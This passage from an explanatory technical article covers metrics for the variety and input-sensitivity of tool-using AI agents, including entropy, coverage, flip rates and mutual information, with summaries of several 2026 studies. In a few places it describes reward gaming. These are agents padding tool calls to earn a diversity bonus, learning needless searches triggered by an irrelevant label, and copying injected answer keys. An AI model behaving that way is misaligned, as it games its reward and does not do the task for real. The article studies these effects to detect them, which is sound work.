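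The table gives long-run values for four agents that each use all four tools:

| Behaviour | Share ever used | Effective number of tools | Repetition rate | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices at 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 100% | 1.2 | 94% | 1.4 |
| Independent choices at 25% each | 100% | 4 | 25% | 16 |
| Fixed cycle through the tools | 100% | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 25 calls to one tool, then 25 to the next | 100% | 4 | 96% | 4.7 |

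The last three agents have the same effective number of tools. The cycling agent follows a rigid routine that is visible only in the pairs, and the agent that works in blocks has a higher repetition rate than the agent with the 97% habit.

### Choices that change the answer

An agent that makes 100 searches with 100 different queries has an effective number of actions of 1 if calls are grouped by tool name, and 100 if they are grouped by tool name and arguments. Neither number is very useful. Free-text arguments make almost every call unique, so it helps to group similar calls first, for example by the document a search returns or the part of an image a crop selects.

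Pooling affects the effective number just as it affects entropy. A perfect agent that needs a different tool for each of four kinds of task scores 4 over all tasks and 1 within any single task. The pooled figure helps detect a habit that spreads across tasks. The within-task figure requires several attempts at the same task, and shows whether training has different behaviours to compare. Dividing the pooled entropy into an input-dependent part and a random part requires a separate calculation.

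Measured coverage also depends on which actions are listed as available. An agent can't delete a slide from an empty deck, so counting that tool as unused on the first turn understates coverage. Tools that achieve nothing inflate it. The software around the agent can also raise measured coverage by adding actions the model never chose. In Schmied and colleagues' experiments, the program executed a random action whenever it found no valid one in the model's output.

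Finally, small samples make entropy look too low, because they miss rare actions and exaggerate chance differences between common ones. An agent that uses 14 tools equally has a true entropy of 2.64. Calculated from 20 calls, the average result is about 2.26, which corresponds to an effective number of 9.5. A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds

(m − 1) / 2n

where m is the number of different actions in the log and n is the number of calls. If 11 tools appear in the 20 calls, the correction is 10/40, or 0.25, and the effective number rises to about 12.3. That is closer to 14 but still too low. With 1,000 calls, the correction is less than 0.01. The formula assumes independent calls, and calls within an episode rarely are, so many short logs from different episodes are better than one long one.

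### Paying an agent for variety

Yuan and colleagues trained an orchestrator, a 4-billion-parameter model that divides a problem into subtasks and assigns them to other models and tools. It can work for up to 12 rounds and make up to four calls at once in each. Its training reward combined correctness, valid formatting, efficiency and diversity. The orchestrator received half of the diversity reward if it averaged at least 1.25 calls per round, and the other half if it used at least three different tools.

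When Yuan and colleagues removed the diversity reward, the number of unique tools per attempt dropped rapidly and stayed low. Accuracy stopped improving early and settled lower than with the full reward. This combination of reduced variety and worse performance defines policy collapse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using more tools, because removing the diversity reward also removed the reward for parallel calls. Parallel calls appear to help on their own. An orchestrator limited to one call at a time averaged 66.5% across eight benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for the full version. Rewarding unique tools also makes the number of unique tools a poor test of success, since the agent could call a third tool just to collect the reward. Two of the tools don't count against the efficiency reward's tool budget, so such calls would carry little penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue that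 the efficiency reward prevented such padding, and the higher accuracy suggests that at least some of the extra variety was useful.

After training, the four most common tools received 24.7%, 21.1%, 20.4% and 18.1% of the calls. The effective number of tools is between 4.9 and 6.1, depending on how the other four shared the remaining 15.7%. The agent also has to name a model for most subtasks, and it split these choices almost equally among three models (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%). Yuan and colleagues interpret the even split as a sign that the agent exploits the models' complementary strengths, but choosing a model at random would produce the same split. Restricting the agent to one of the three models lowered its average score by 4.9 points, which is stronger evidence for their interpretation.

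### Does reasoning reduce variety?

Many agents write out some reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, report that this makes their actions less varied during training, an effect they call exploration contraction. They measured the entropy of the model's output at each token of the action and took the average:

H_action = (1/k) Σ_j H(token j | the input and the action's earlier tokens)

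where k is the number of tokens in the action. On the household game ALFWorld, this entropy was generally lower when the model had reasoned first.

Success rates often improved without the reasoning. With GRPO, removing it raised success on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 83.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 86.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO also did better without reasoning on the shopping task WebShop, and a variant of GRPO did better without it on both tasks. PPO did worse without reasoning in three of four comparisons. Models trained only to copy expert demonstrations did much worse without it, and the smaller one fell from 39.7% to 19.9% on ALFWorld. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model act well on what it already knows but sometimes to hinder further learning by trial and error.

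Zhang and Zhang's remedy trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent chooses an action and then writes a justification, with extra randomness at the tokens where actions diverge. In the second, it follows the usual order. For the smaller model, success on ALFWorld rose from 73% with ordinary GRPO to 83%. Without the extra randomness it was 81%, so most of the gain came from the two-stage order.

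The entropy measurement is weaker evidence than the success rates because it is averaged over tokens, so the result depends on how many tokens an action contains. If an agent chooses between two objects with equal probability and the other four tokens of the action are certain, the choice has an entropy of 0.69, but the average over all five tokens is 0.14. Adding the token entropies instead of averaging them avoids this problem.

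Entropy measured after the reasoning can also miss variety that arises during the reasoning. Suppose an agent's reasoning concludes "look in the fridge" on half its attempts and "look in the cabinet" on the other half, and its action always follows the conclusion. The entropy of the action after the reasoning is zero, although the agent explores both places equally. Zhang and Zhang argue that different lines of reasoning often lead to the same actions, but testing this directly would mean generating new reasoning on every attempt and counting the complete actions that result.

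In Schmied and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reasoning increased coverage. They used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Rewards vary by chance, so the agent has to try the arms to learn which is best on average. With 10 arms and 50 picks, Gemma 2 models tried only about 25% of the arms when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. With 20 arms, even the largest models reached only 45%. Coverage stopped growing after about 10 picks, because the models settled on the best arm they had found.

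The two findings are compatible because Zhang and Zhang measured the spread of possibilities at one decision, while Schmied and colleagues counted what the agent tried over 50 decisions. For example, an agent that reasons "I haven't tried the blue button yet" and then presses it has no entropy at that step, but its coverage increases.

In bandit problems, a low effective number can accompany good behaviour. An agent that tries all 10 arms once and then picks the best one 40 more times has a share ever used of 100% but an effective number of only 2.4. In the same 50 pulls, an agent that picks at random would try 99.5% of the arms on average and have a much higher effective number, but it would earn far less.

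Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's coverage by 12 percentage points, after an initial fall. Training penalised invalid outputs, which were replaced with random actions, so part of that fall might reflect fewer random actions. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried arm the agent chose during training raised coverage further, from about 50% to 70%, and brought the agent's choices closer to the best possible ones. Making the agent try every arm at the start helped most. The largest model then performed almost as well as a standard bandit algorithm, so its main weakness was failing to gather information. These results come from small problems with an obvious list of options, which tool libraries seldom have.

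### When tool use disappears and accuracy rises

Kim and colleagues describe an agent whose accuracy improved even though its falling coverage looked like a collapse. The 7-billion-parameter agent answers questions about images, such as which of two objects a person is facing. Its only tool zooms in on part of the image. The agent could already use this tool, and did so in about 20% of its attempts at the start of the new training.

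Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space and tested it on 5,250 others. Ordinary training reduced tool use to about 2%, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. They then varied the training:

| Training | Attempts that use the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
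| Entropy bonus | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

Banning the tool throughout training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, even though the agent that was allowed to use it had almost stopped doing so by the end of training. Kim and colleagues conclude that zooming in with the tool early in training teaches the model something it can later apply without the tool.

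The tool bonus added reward for a correct answer if the agent had zoomed in at least once, even if the crop was pointless. It made the agent zoom in every time, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, possibly in part because the agent kept looking at the same places. Kim and colleagues compared the areas it selected in 50 attempts at each question, measuring overlap as the area two crops share divided by the total area they cover. At step 40, which they class as early in training, overlap averaged 0.557 with the tool bonus and 0.554 with ordinary training, although the agent with the bonus made about three times as many crops. Its reasoning before each crop also became shorter and more repetitive.

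The entropy bonus rewarded more varied reasoning and crops whenever average token entropy fell below 0.9. It reduced the overlap between crops to 0.494 and produced the highest accuracy, but tool use still fell to about 3%. When Kim and colleagues applied the bonus for only the first 60 of roughly 100 training steps, accuracy reached 62.5%, so most of the benefit came from early exploration.

The comparison between the entropy runs is the best support for the scaffolding explanation. The entropy bonus added 3.7 points when the agent had its tool but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points when the tool was banned, so more varied wording alone was not enough to raise accuracy. The 1.1-point drop from the ban is less certain, because with 5,250 questions, chance can shift a single score by about 0.7 points (one standard error), and training the same model again might shift it more. Kim and colleagues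 also report the best score reached during training for the entropy runs, which tends to overstate their accuracy. But the three main methods ranked in the same order in a test on medical images with several different tools, where accuracy was 46.3% with ordinary training, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with an entropy bonus.

Final tool use would have been a poor guide for someone monitoring the agent. The ordinary run and the entropy run ended with 2% and 3% tool use, but their accuracy differed by 3.7 points. If using the tool and answering directly count as two actions, the effective number of actions is 1.10 at 2% tool use and 1.00 at 100%, so the run that abandoned the tool and the run that always used it look almost equally narrow. Crop locations were more informative because they showed how much the agent varied the tool's arguments within the same question while it was still learning.

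Whether the ordinary run counts as policy collapse depends on what it is compared with. On the trained task, it performed better than its starting model but worse than the entropy run. On a separate test of depth perception, its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.7%.

### How many tools should an agent need?

An agent may have a low share ever used because most of its tools are irrelevant. Majumdar (2026), in *Greedy Is Enough*, argues that agents with thousands of tools typically need only a few of them in any one deployment. If five tools out of 1,000 matter and an agent uses those five equally, its share ever used is 0.5%, but its effective number is 5 and it has used every tool that matters.

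Majumdar presents this as an empirical observation but offers no measurements of tool use, and the mathematics takes it as an assumption. In the model, the reward depends on the chosen action and a description of the situation with d dimensions, and only k of the M available actions have any effect on it. A simple procedure can then find the relevant actions by repeatedly adding the one that best explains the rewards not yet accounted for. The amount of data it needs grows in proportion to

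k × d × ln M

If few actions matter, the data requirement grows with the logarithm of the library size M, so going from 1,000 tools to a million only doubles it. Without that assumption, the requirement grows in proportion to M.

The agent still has to explore, because Majumdar's proof requires enough trials of every relevant action, and an agent that has already settled on one tool won't provide them. But the argument does suggest measuring coverage against only the tools that matter for the tasks at hand. Evaluators have to identify those tools from a source other than the agent's own log, such as expert demonstrations or tests that remove one tool at a time, because otherwise an agent that uses a single tool will appear to cover everything it needs.

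### Coverage of the best response

Theorists use "coverage" for something else: how readily a model produces the best response to a prompt. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

C_π = average over prompts x of 1 / π(Y*_x | x)

where Y*_x is the set of best responses to prompt x. For one prompt, this is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best response, so smaller values are better. If the model gives the best response to one prompt 50% of the time and to another 1% of the time, its response coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

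An agent with higher action coverage can have worse response coverage. Suppose one of 14 tools is right for a task. An agent that always picks it has an effective number of 1 and a response coverage of 1, the best possible. An agent that picks at random has an effective number of 14, the highest possible, but needs 14 attempts on average to choose correctly.

Huang and colleagues prove that response coverage can collapse while the average reward rises. To see how this can start, suppose a policy picks the best action 10% of the time, a good one 80% and a bad one 10%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward J is 0.82. The policy gradient for each action's logit is π(a) × (r(a) − J), which gives 0.018, 0.064 and −0.082. The good action's logit rises more than three times as fast as the best action's because the policy picks it more often. After one update with a step size of 1, the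 average reward rises to 0.831, but the probability of the best action falls from 10% to 9.7%.

In this example the best action would eventually recover. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the decline goes much further before the recovery begins. They consider REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, starting from a model with a response coverage of 6 or better. To bring the average reward to within ε of the maximum and keep it there, training has to pass through a stage where response coverage is as poor as

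C_π = exp(c / √ε)

with c roughly constant. If c were 1, this would be about 3,000 for ε = 1/64 and about 485 million for ε = 1/400. The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to C_π, because an action with a tiny probability has a tiny slope. Yet sampling from the original model would have produced a best response in about six attempts.

The proof uses exact gradients, so the collapse occurs even without sampling noise. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent it. A strong penalty keeps the policy from improving enough, while one weak enough to permit the improvement also permits the loss of coverage, and pulls the policy back strongly only after most of that loss has occurred.

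Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference model with the latest policy at regular intervals. The penalty can then be strong, because each stage has to make only a small improvement. If training solved every stage exactly, the policy after t stages would be

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(t η r(x, y))

where π_base is the original model and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The best responses have the largest factor, so their share can't fall. When training solves each stage only approximately but accurately enough, the policy still produces a best response at least half as often as the original model for most prompts.

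The theorem shows that this collapse can happen, but not how common it is. It concerns one constructed problem with a single prompt, and the guarantees for complete training algorithms assume a simplified class of models. The analysis also treats a response as one choice, but a tool-using agent makes many choices and gets new information between them.

Response coverage is practical to estimate on tasks with a checkable answer. If 16 of 64 attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is 4 attempts per success. If none succeed, the success rate is probably below about 5%, but many more attempts are needed to tell whether the model succeeds rarely or has lost the ability. The original model, run on the same tasks, serves as the baseline. A rise in attempts per success after training indicates a loss of coverage that the average reward may not show.

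## How choices move when irrelevant input changes

Coverage shows which actions an agent takes but not what prompts them. One way to find out is to apply an irrelevant perturbation, which is a change to the input that shouldn't change the right action, such as a typo in a request or a reference label in front of it. If the agent's choice of tool changes anyway, that choice depends partly on something irrelevant to the task.

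### Running the test

The evaluator starts with tasks whose right next action is clear, or for which some tools are clearly useless. For each task, the evaluator writes several variants, perhaps by adding spelling mistakes, paraphrasing the task or reordering the list of tools. The evaluator then samples several of the agent's actions on the original and on each variant, and compares the choices. Finally, the evaluator subtracts the disagreement that random sampling alone would have produced.

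A test of whether irrelevant input changes an agent's choices has to compare those choices at the same point in the episode. Once an agent makes a different first call, it gets a different result, so its later calls respond to a different conversation. Comparing only the first action avoids this, as does replaying the same conversation up to a chosen turn.

A test of how an agent responds to irrelevant input changes also has to use the same copy of the model throughout. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that removing 20% of the channels in an agent's feed-forward layers nearly collapsed its performance in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A compressed copy can therefore behave differently on identical input.

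### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the chosen action differs between the original and the changed input. If the agent picks action a with probability p(a) on the original and q(a) on the variant, the flip rate for independent samples is

F = 1 − Σ p(a) q(a)

The sum is the probability that the two samples agree. But an agent that samples its actions also disagrees with itself when nothing has changed. The noise floor is the flip rate between two samples from the same unchanged input:

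F₀ = 1 − Σ p(a)²

If an agent picks one tool 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two independent samples will both pick the first tool 64% of the time and both pick the second 4% of the time, so they will disagree 32% of the time.

Now suppose the flip rate after adding typos is 35%. This is only 3 points above the noise floor, so it doesn't show that spelling affects a third of the agent's decisions. With two tools, the 3-point increase corresponds to the first tool's share falling from 80% to 75%, but it could also be chance. With 100 pairs of each kind, the difference has a standard error of nearly 7 points. About 2,000 pairs of each kind would be needed for 3 points to equal two standard errors.

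Each task has its own noise floor, so the evaluator should subtract it task by task and then average the results. If an agent always searches on one task and always calculates on another, its noise floor is zero on both. Pooling the two tasks first would give a floor of 50%, high enough to hide a large real effect.

Subtraction can also mislead when a variant makes the agent more decisive. If typos led the 80/20 agent to pick the first tool every time, the flip rate would be 20%, which is 12 points below the floor, even though the policy had changed. Using the average of the two inputs' noise floors solves this, because

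F − (F₀ + F₀′)/2 = ½ Σ (p(a) − q(a))²

where F₀′ is the variant's noise floor. The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the example it is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04.

Some evaluators avoid the noise floor by making the agent always take its most probable action, but this discards information about how close the choice was. A shift from 51/49 to 49/51 then counts as a complete change, while a much larger shift from 95/5 to 55/45 counts as no change.

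### Total variation and numerical actions

Total variation distance uses the same probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any action or group of actions. It is 0.05 for a shift from 80/20 to 75/25, and 0.40 for a shift from 80/20 to 40/60, where the flip rate is 56%. Total variation is easier to interpret than a flip rate because it is zero when nothing has changed, but this holds only for exact probabilities. With 10 samples of each input, two identical 80/20 policies would appear about 0.14 apart on average. Comparing two batches of samples from the unchanged input gives the size of this error.

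Neither measure suits actions that are numbers. If an agent sets a maximum price for a shopping search, a change from $50 to $51 counts as much as a change from $50 to $500. The variance across variants takes the size of the change into account:

S² = Σ (m_v − m̄)² / (V − 1) − σ² / n

Here m_v is the average number the agent chooses on variant v, m̄ is the mean of those averages, and V is the number of variants. The second term removes sampling noise. In it, σ² is the variance of repeated choices on one variant and n is the number of samples from each. Suppose four variants give average limits of $48, $50, $50 and $52. The first term is 8/3, or 2.67. If σ² is 20 and the agent made 10 choices per variant, the noise term is 2, which is three quarters of the apparent sensitivity and leaves 0.67.

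### A label that triggers needless searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used paired inputs to show that reinforcement learning can make a model's choice of tool depend on an irrelevant cue. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a web search tool and a Python interpreter, and trained it with GRPO for 30 steps on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, where search helps, and half were mathematics problems from the DeepMath set, where Python helps. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

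Each run added one cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. The cues included a label imitating an entry in a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them carried information about which tool a question needed.

After training, the agent received mathematics problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training.

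| Cue | Test problems | Search rate without cue | With cue | Accuracy without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 54.0% | 53.4% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 57.8% | 56.4% |
| Answer instruction | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 93.4% | 81.6% |
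| Answer instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 57.4% | 48.8% |

The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points. Two controls link this increase to the training. Before reinforcement learning, none of the three cues raised the model's search rate by more than 0.4 points. In models trained on the same questions without a cue, the largest increase was 1.8 points.

Yang and colleagues measured a difference in rates, not a flip rate. If a cue adds searches on some questions and removes them on others, these changes may cancel out in a difference in rates. That could hardly have happened here, because there were almost no searches without the cue.

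Accuracy would not have revealed the web-index habit, since it differed by only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on DeepMath. The agent could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. Coverage would have been misleading, because an agent that adds searches to its Python calls appears more varied. The training reward did not penalise needless searches. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary calls, the extra searches almost disappeared.

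The answer instruction reduced accuracy more, lowering it by 11.8 points on GSM8K, although it raised the search rate far less than the web-index label did. It made no difference to GSM8K accuracy in the model trained without cues, so the drop there seems to come from what the agent learned to associate with the instruction. On DeepMath, the agent's accuracy fell by 8.6 points, but the instruction also lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in the model trained without cues, which accounts for more than half of the fall.

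### Why some cues took hold and others did not

Yang and colleagues also reversed the experiment, putting cues that suggest programming on the mathematics problems and none on the factual questions. These cues included a notebook header and the line that opens a Python script. The agent did not learn to call Python needlessly on factual questions. After this training, the cues raised the rate of such calls by at most 5.2 points, compared with up to 5.3 points in models that had never seen the cues in training.

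Their explanation is that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. Accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The way GRPO assigns credit makes this plausible. If attempts that use search tend to score higher than those that don't, each update makes searching more probable given everything in the prompt, including the cue. If calling Python makes little difference to success, updates don't consistently make Python calls more probable, so they don't consistently link the cue to Python.

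The strong effects also required a cue that already suggested the tool the agent was learning to use. When Yang and colleagues put the programming cues on the factual questions, the agent learned to search well but barely connected searching with the cue. The largest increase in search rate on mathematics problems was 3.5 points, while the rate in the corresponding control fell by about 2 points. The web-index label, the reference tag and the answer instruction had no clear effect on Python use when they accompanied the mathematics problems.

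Competence is still an uncertain explanation, because the experiment compares only two tools and two kinds of question, with one training run per setting. Search and Python also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would train the agent on mathematics until its use of Python clearly improved, then check whether the programming cues had begun to affect its choices.

A cue does not have to be a perfect predictor in training. Yang and colleagues varied the share of questions with the answer instruction that were factual:

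| Share of cued questions that were factual | Rise in search rate on DeepMath | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanishes as the correlation drops from 80% to 70%. Below that level, the results rise slightly as the correlation weakens, which suggests noise of a couple of points. The threshold might differ for other cues. Correlations above 80% are easy to create by accident. If a developer merges several datasets and each has its own formatting instruction, every instruction predicts its dataset perfectly.

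### When the tools change their names

An agent can also come to depend on the names of its tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting tool names in 16 environments. One version replaced the names with synonyms, so that "click" became "press", and the other replaced them with meaningless codes such as "z1". The descriptions still explained what each tool did, and a program translated each new name back to the old one before executing the call, so the tasks did not change.

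Developers had trained these agents to imitate records of a stronger model at work, without reinforcement learning. The training used no reward, so dependence on names is not in itself evidence of a reward shortcut.

The imitation-trained agents often did much worse after the renaming. In SciWorld, a text-based world of science tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 82.2 with the original names, 53.0 with synonyms and 51.2 with codes. Before training, it had scored 48.3, 41.9 and 41.7. Training therefore still helped after the renaming, but by much less than the original score implied. With synonyms, the trained model averaged 13.2 calls per task to names that no longer existed, compared with 0.15 before training. In WebShop, one agent kept trying to click even after receiving an instruction from the environment to use "press" instead.

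Gu and colleagues also measured preference by offering both names at once. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

IR = exp( (1/K) Σ ln[(n_old + α) / (n_new + α)] )

where K is the number of tasks, n_old and n_new count the calls to the old and new names in one task, and α is a small constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. An IR of 3 means that the agent uses the old name about three times as often as the new one in a typical task. They ran each test with the old names listed first and again with the new names first, in case the agent simply favoured whatever came first.

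The logarithm stops long episodes from dominating. Suppose an agent calls the old name 20 times in one task and the new name once in another. The ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the IR is √10.5, or about 3.2.

In SciWorld, four imitation-trained models had IRs of 2.65 to 7.69, up from 0.22 to 0.88 before training. In a household environment, two other trained agents had IRs of 9.9 and 15.5. Most other values were close to 1, but this doesn't guarantee that renaming is harmless. The middle-sized AgentLM model had an IR of 1.00 in WebShop, yet its score there fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when only the synonyms were available. An agent that made no valid calls under either name would also have an IR of 1, so reports of IR should include the number of calls.

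Gu and colleagues suggest that agents depend more on names when they have to learn many tools from few examples. SciWorld, with 26 renamed actions, fits this explanation, but WebShop produced some of the largest falls with only two actions.

Early in one model's training on database tasks, its score with the original names rose while its scores with new names fell and IR increased. The gap later narrowed on these tasks, but in SciWorld it persisted through all eight passes over the data. A developer who looked only at scores from the original interface would have missed the gap.

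### Twenty-two kinds of disturbance

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on a wider range of changes in *AgentRobustBench*. They applied 22 types of perturbation to 199 tasks, producing 3,522 altered cases. They linked each type to a fault reported in real agent software or to published research.

| What changes | Types | Examples | Typical fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | 4 | Typos, paraphrased requests, reworded tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
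| Tools on offer | 6 | A second tool with the same name, a similar but wrong tool | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | 6 | Notes on cost or speed, misleading or shortened names | About 40 points |
| Result of the first call | 6 | A time-out, a rate limit, a garbled response | About 30 points |

Only the first group cleanly fits the definition of an irrelevant perturbation. In the third group, some variants add a sentence to the request, such as an instruction to use the cheapest tool, and others rename the correct tool, which changes the correct call. The fourth group tests whether an agent recovers from an error. The large drops are therefore evidence of fragility, but not of sensitivity to irrelevant input.

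All 21 models did slightly worse in the first group. Each drop was smaller than the margin of error of about 7 points, but a small real effect is likely because every model dropped. Larger models were not reliably more stable in the third and fourth groups. The most common failure in the third group was picking a wrong tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description gave a higher cost. Like the web-index label, the name suggested an action that the rest of the input didn't support.

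Zhou and colleagues measured drops in accuracy, always using the model's most probable output. Accuracy stays the same when the model switches from one wrong call to another, or when a correction on one task offsets a new error on another. A model whose accuracy falls by 2 points may therefore have changed its choice on far more than 2% of tasks.

### Mapping how far a choice holds

The experiments described so far test only a few changes, but in a small enough environment every change can be tested. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It describes each state by a few factors and defines a step as the smallest possible change to one of them. Its algorithm starts from a given state and moves outwards one step at a time for as long as the action stays the same. The states it reaches with the same action form the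 robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals, which show the smallest changes that alter the choice.

They applied this to Taxi, a grid game in which a state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In one state, the taxi is in the same square as the passenger and should pick them up. An untrained policy drove into a wall, and its robustness region contained 9 states. The trained policy picked the passenger up, and its region contained 3 states that differed only in the destination, which doesn't matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should.

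In another state, the taxi had to drive south towards a passenger. Halfway through training, the policy sent the taxi the wrong way, and its region contained only one state. By the end of training, it sent the taxi south, and the region had grown to 125 states.

Training therefore shrank the region for one correct action and enlarged it for another, so a region's size is a poor indicator of whether a policy is healthy. Policy health depends on which factors can vary within a region. The pickup region is good because it covers different destinations but ends when the location changes.

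A written request has no such short list of factors, and Elashkin and Grumberg did not test language models. An evaluator could still define a few, such as the presence of a label, the order of the tools and their names. Changing one factor at a time, then two together, would show the smallest combination that alters the agent's choice.

### Checking that a change is irrelevant

A high flip rate counts against an agent only if the right action stayed the same when the input changed. Zhou and colleagues checked their text changes by asking a language model to rate about 50 pairs of each type for equivalence of meaning, from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.72 to 5.00, and no pair scored 2 or lower. But among the lowest-rated pairs, one typo altered a patient's name, which the agent had to copy into its call, and one paraphrase changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure", which is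 a different quantity.

If an evaluator checks 50 pairs and finds none seriously flawed, the true rate of seriously flawed pairs could still be as high as about 6%, which is larger than the fall in accuracy these changes caused. When an effect is this small, the evaluator needs to read the cases where the action flipped, because flawed variants will be concentrated among them.

Gu and colleagues had several experts review each synonym, and also ran agents that had not trained on the environments. If renaming itself made a task harder, those agents should have done worse too. They mostly didn't, but in one version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when codes replaced the names. In that case, the renaming can't be treated as neutral, and a similar fall in a trained agent would be weak evidence that it had memorised names.

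A cue that is irrelevant to the choice of tool can still affect the score. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the answer instruction lowered DeepMath accuracy by 3.6 points before any reinforcement learning. The comparison of search rates is still valid, but the comparison of accuracy needs the model before reinforcement learning as a control.

The most direct way to check whether a change in the agent's choice matters is to run both actions on both versions of the task and compare the results on the intended measure. If the better action differs between versions, the change in wording was relevant. If both actions do equally well on both versions, the change in the agent's choice was real but harmless, as when an agent switches between two search engines that return the same page.

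### Stability without competence

A low flip rate shows only that the agent ignored the features the evaluator changed. Typos and paraphrases would probably not have exposed the web-index habit, because both versions of each question would have had the label or both would have lacked it. To find the habit, someone had to suspect the label. Developers can look for features that are likely to cause such habits by listing the phrases and tags that appear almost exclusively with one tool in the training data.

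An agent can pass every such test without doing anything useful. At the end of its training, the slide-making agent called `review_deck` on every turn. If it did so regardless of the brief, its flip rate and noise floor would both be zero, which is a perfect result, even though it would never make a slide.

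## Whether choices follow the input that matters

The opposite test would catch an agent that calls `review_deck` on every turn. The evaluator makes a relevant change, which alters the input so that a different action becomes right, and checks whether the agent takes that action. For instance, the evaluator might replay a slide-making conversation up to the result of a search. In one version, the result contains the sales figures the brief requires, so the agent should call `create_outline` next. In the other, the result is an empty page, so the agent should search again.

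### Scoring a relevant change

An agent can change its action and still be wrong, so the flip rate alone is not enough for this test. A stricter score is the follow rate, the share of pairs in which the agent takes the right action on both versions. If the agent is right with probability p on the original and q on the changed version, and the samples are independent, the follow rate is p × q. An agent that is right 80% of the time on each version therefore has a follow rate of 64%. An agent that chooses between the two actions with equal probability flips in 50% of pairs but follows in only 25%. An agent that always takes the same action has a follow rate of zero.

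Evaluators can reduce sampling noise by using the same random numbers for both versions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a similar approach to infer which actions an agent would have taken under an edited prompt. Suppose an agent searches whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.80, and an edit lowers that threshold to 0.75. With shared random numbers, the action changes in exactly 5% of cases. With independent ones, it changes in 35% of cases, mostly because of noise. Sharing random numbers works well for a single choice, but a different action also leads to a different tool result. The evaluator then has to run the tool to get that result or approximate it with a model of the environment.

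*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a test of whether agents use relevant information, in which evaluators inject solutions into the agents' environments. Leading agents consistently found the solutions but ignored them. Changes to the tools, the prompt and the amount of reasoning affected the gap between finding and using solutions but did not close it, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks widened it. However, if the injected solution is an answer key, copying it is a reward shortcut, and an agent that ignores it and continues the task is doing what its designers wanted. Evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand whether the new information should change the agent's action.

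### Splitting entropy in two

Writing pairs by hand limits the test to a few tasks. Mutual information gives a similar measure for a whole set of tasks at once, through the identity

H(A) = I(X; A) + H(A | X)

H(A) is the entropy of the agent's actions pooled over all tasks. H(A | X) is the entropy of its actions for a single input, averaged over inputs. The difference, I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X), is the mutual information between input and action, or input dependence. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the agent's action.

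Take the earlier example of two equally likely tasks, a factual question and a sum, and two tools, search and a calculator:

| Policy | Total entropy | Input dependence | Entropy within one input | Right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right tool | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Always searches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The first two policies have the same total entropy but opposite input dependence. The last two have the same input dependence and success rate, although one policy's choices look as varied as possible and the other's never vary.

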